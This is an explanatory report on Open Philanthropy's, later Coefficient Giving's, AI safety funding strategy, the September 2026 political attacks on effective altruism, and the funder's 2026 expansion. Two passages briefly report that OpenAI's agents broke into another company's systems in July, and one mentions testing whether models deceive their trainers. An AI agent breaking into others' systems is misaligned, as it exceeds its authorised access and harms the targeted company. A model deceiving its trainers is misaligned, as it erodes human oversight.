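In Open Philanthropy's own account of this period, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen wrote that there weren't many obvious ways to improve the outcome when it started work on AI in 2015. They quoted Muehlhauser's 2020 questions about regulation and faster development, and said this uncertainty was why Open Philanthropy had paid for academic research, new institutions and the training of experts. Berger and Oehlsen considered it "a feature of our approach, not a bug" that Open Philanthropy gave grantees a lot of freedom and so ended up with many who disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them.

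They illustrated this with two papers, both from groups Open Philanthropy had funded, on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy had also held a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI risk, and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its views.

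A funder that doesn't know which side of a scientific dispute is right has good reason to fund both, since better experiments may settle it. This works less well in politics. If one grantee campaigns for a licensing law and another campaigns against it, their efforts may cancel out, and the funder will have paid for both campaigns without changing the law. The disagreement is still useful if officials hear better arguments as a result, but then the funder is paying for a debate and can't claim credit for the outcome.

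Berger and Oehlsen didn't say whether the early institutions had given good advice, and they named no early grant that had failed. A candid review by a hits-based funder should have had some disappointments to report. The two did check one early forecast, the 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. It had "felt very bold at the time", but by 2025 the median forecast on the site Metaculus for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was June 2033.

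By then Open Philanthropy divided its AI work into three pillars. The first, "visibility", meant finding out what AI systems can do, for example by testing whether they would help someone build a weapon or deceive the people training them. The second, "safeguards", covered technical protections and policy. The policy examples included "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises certain protections if its models reach certain capabilities, and California's SB 53, which has since become law. Open Philanthropy had funded some but not all of the work it listed. The third, "capacity", included fellowships, career advice and conferences.

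Visibility and safeguards both involve specific things to measure or put in place, and Allan Dafoe had predicted this kind of shift in 2020. Berger and Oehlsen kept capacity alongside them because they thought the field still had far too few people, and because it now had to grow "on a deadline". The aim in 2020 had been to have people ready for future proposals, but when proposals existed in 2025, there were still too few people to work on them.

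Two of their other views matter for the security grants. They thought it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries, which is in slight tension with the 2019 case for CSET, which included a warning about officials who cared too much about technological superiority. They also wanted safety to remain a bipartisan cause and thought attempts to make it partisan were a mistake.

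### The attacks of September 2026

A year later, in September 2026, the attempt came from the top of the government. Several leaders of AI companies called for slower development, and Trump replied that fears of AI were a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes how the Defense Department joined in by posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, who advises Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism. Scribner cited Open Philanthropy and its 2017 grant to OpenAI as an example of the movement's funding.

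The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has also accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) treated the posts as part of a coordinated campaign that cast the movement as the enemy.

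These are among the officials Open Philanthropy had spent years trying to reach. Michael's job includes deciding which technologies the Pentagon develops, and Matheny wrote his checklist for people who make that kind of decision. A think tank that publishes excellent work on AI accidents can still lose its audience if an undersecretary's staff worry about being seen with it.

The damage may also spread from one grantee to another. CSET, RAND, CNAS and Horizon have all taken money from the same funder, so an attack on the funder can hurt all of them at once. Muehlhauser's approach supported several think tanks, a training programme and fellows in both parties' offices, but that variety only limits the harm from problems at a single grantee, such as a director leaving or a poor report.

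The damage may be limited. Hegseth, Michael and Sacks are political figures, and the career officials who read most think-tank reports will outlast them. As far as Muehlhauser knew in 2021, most of the people the governance grants paid weren't longtermists. Officials who have known Danzig or Scharre for years are unlikely to think either belongs to a dystopian movement. It is too early to tell whether any grantee has lost access.

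The public seems to have moved the other way. Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Open Philanthropy had invested much more in earning officials' trust than in persuading voters, and by late 2026 voters looked like the more receptive audience. This partly supports the people who had wanted more advocacy.

Some of the policies have also fared better than the movement's reputation. In October, about a month after his Fox interview, Michael was assigned to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. Hashim and Irwin reported that the order came from the first meeting of the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's new task force on AI, which also commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. Incident reporting was on Muehlhauser's list in 2023. That doesn't show that he or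 his grantees influenced the order, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July and any government might have wanted to hear about the next such case. Michael will need people who know how to design a reporting system, though he may not want to ask some of the best qualified.

### Coefficient Giving in late 2026

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, responded to faster progress in AI by spending much more. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It gave a new organisation, Resolution, $160 million for alignment research, nearly three times the grant that founded CSET.

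Coefficient Giving also decides faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. An initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was approved 12 days after the first conversation. He is setting up an institute to get top mathematicians working on AI safety. This speed makes sense if transformative AI may arrive within a few years, as many of the staff now think. But quick decisions suit technical research better than policy, where a grant is more likely to backfire and a second reviewer is more likely to notice the risk. The faster process covers the whole portfolio, and Coefficient Giving didn't say whether policy grants get extra scrutiny.

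The announcement contains little about policy. Coefficient Giving had recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, and it renewed its support for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, with $68 million over three years. It still offers money for training and career changes through its *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*.

In September 2026 Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how much those companies were worth. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents.

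Anthropic went public in November, and that month Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen to safety groups if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspected that Moskovitz's fortune was heavily exposed to AI. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz had moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Anyone the charity pays to advise a government on slowing down AI can expect to be questioned about that financial interest.

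In September Coefficient Giving also launched a call for people to start new AI safety organisations. *Project Tailwind* (2026) tells would-be founders that there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The reasoning is that other dangerous industries have institutions to keep them safe, such as accident investigators in aviation and independent auditors in finance, while AI has only begun to build its own. *Project Tailwind* names talent as the only bottleneck, whereas in 2021 Muehlhauser listed three, including not knowing which goals to pursue. In 2019 Open Philanthropy built a think tank around one rare candidate, Matheny. For Tailwind it is sending out talent scouts, hosting pitch days and paying a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.
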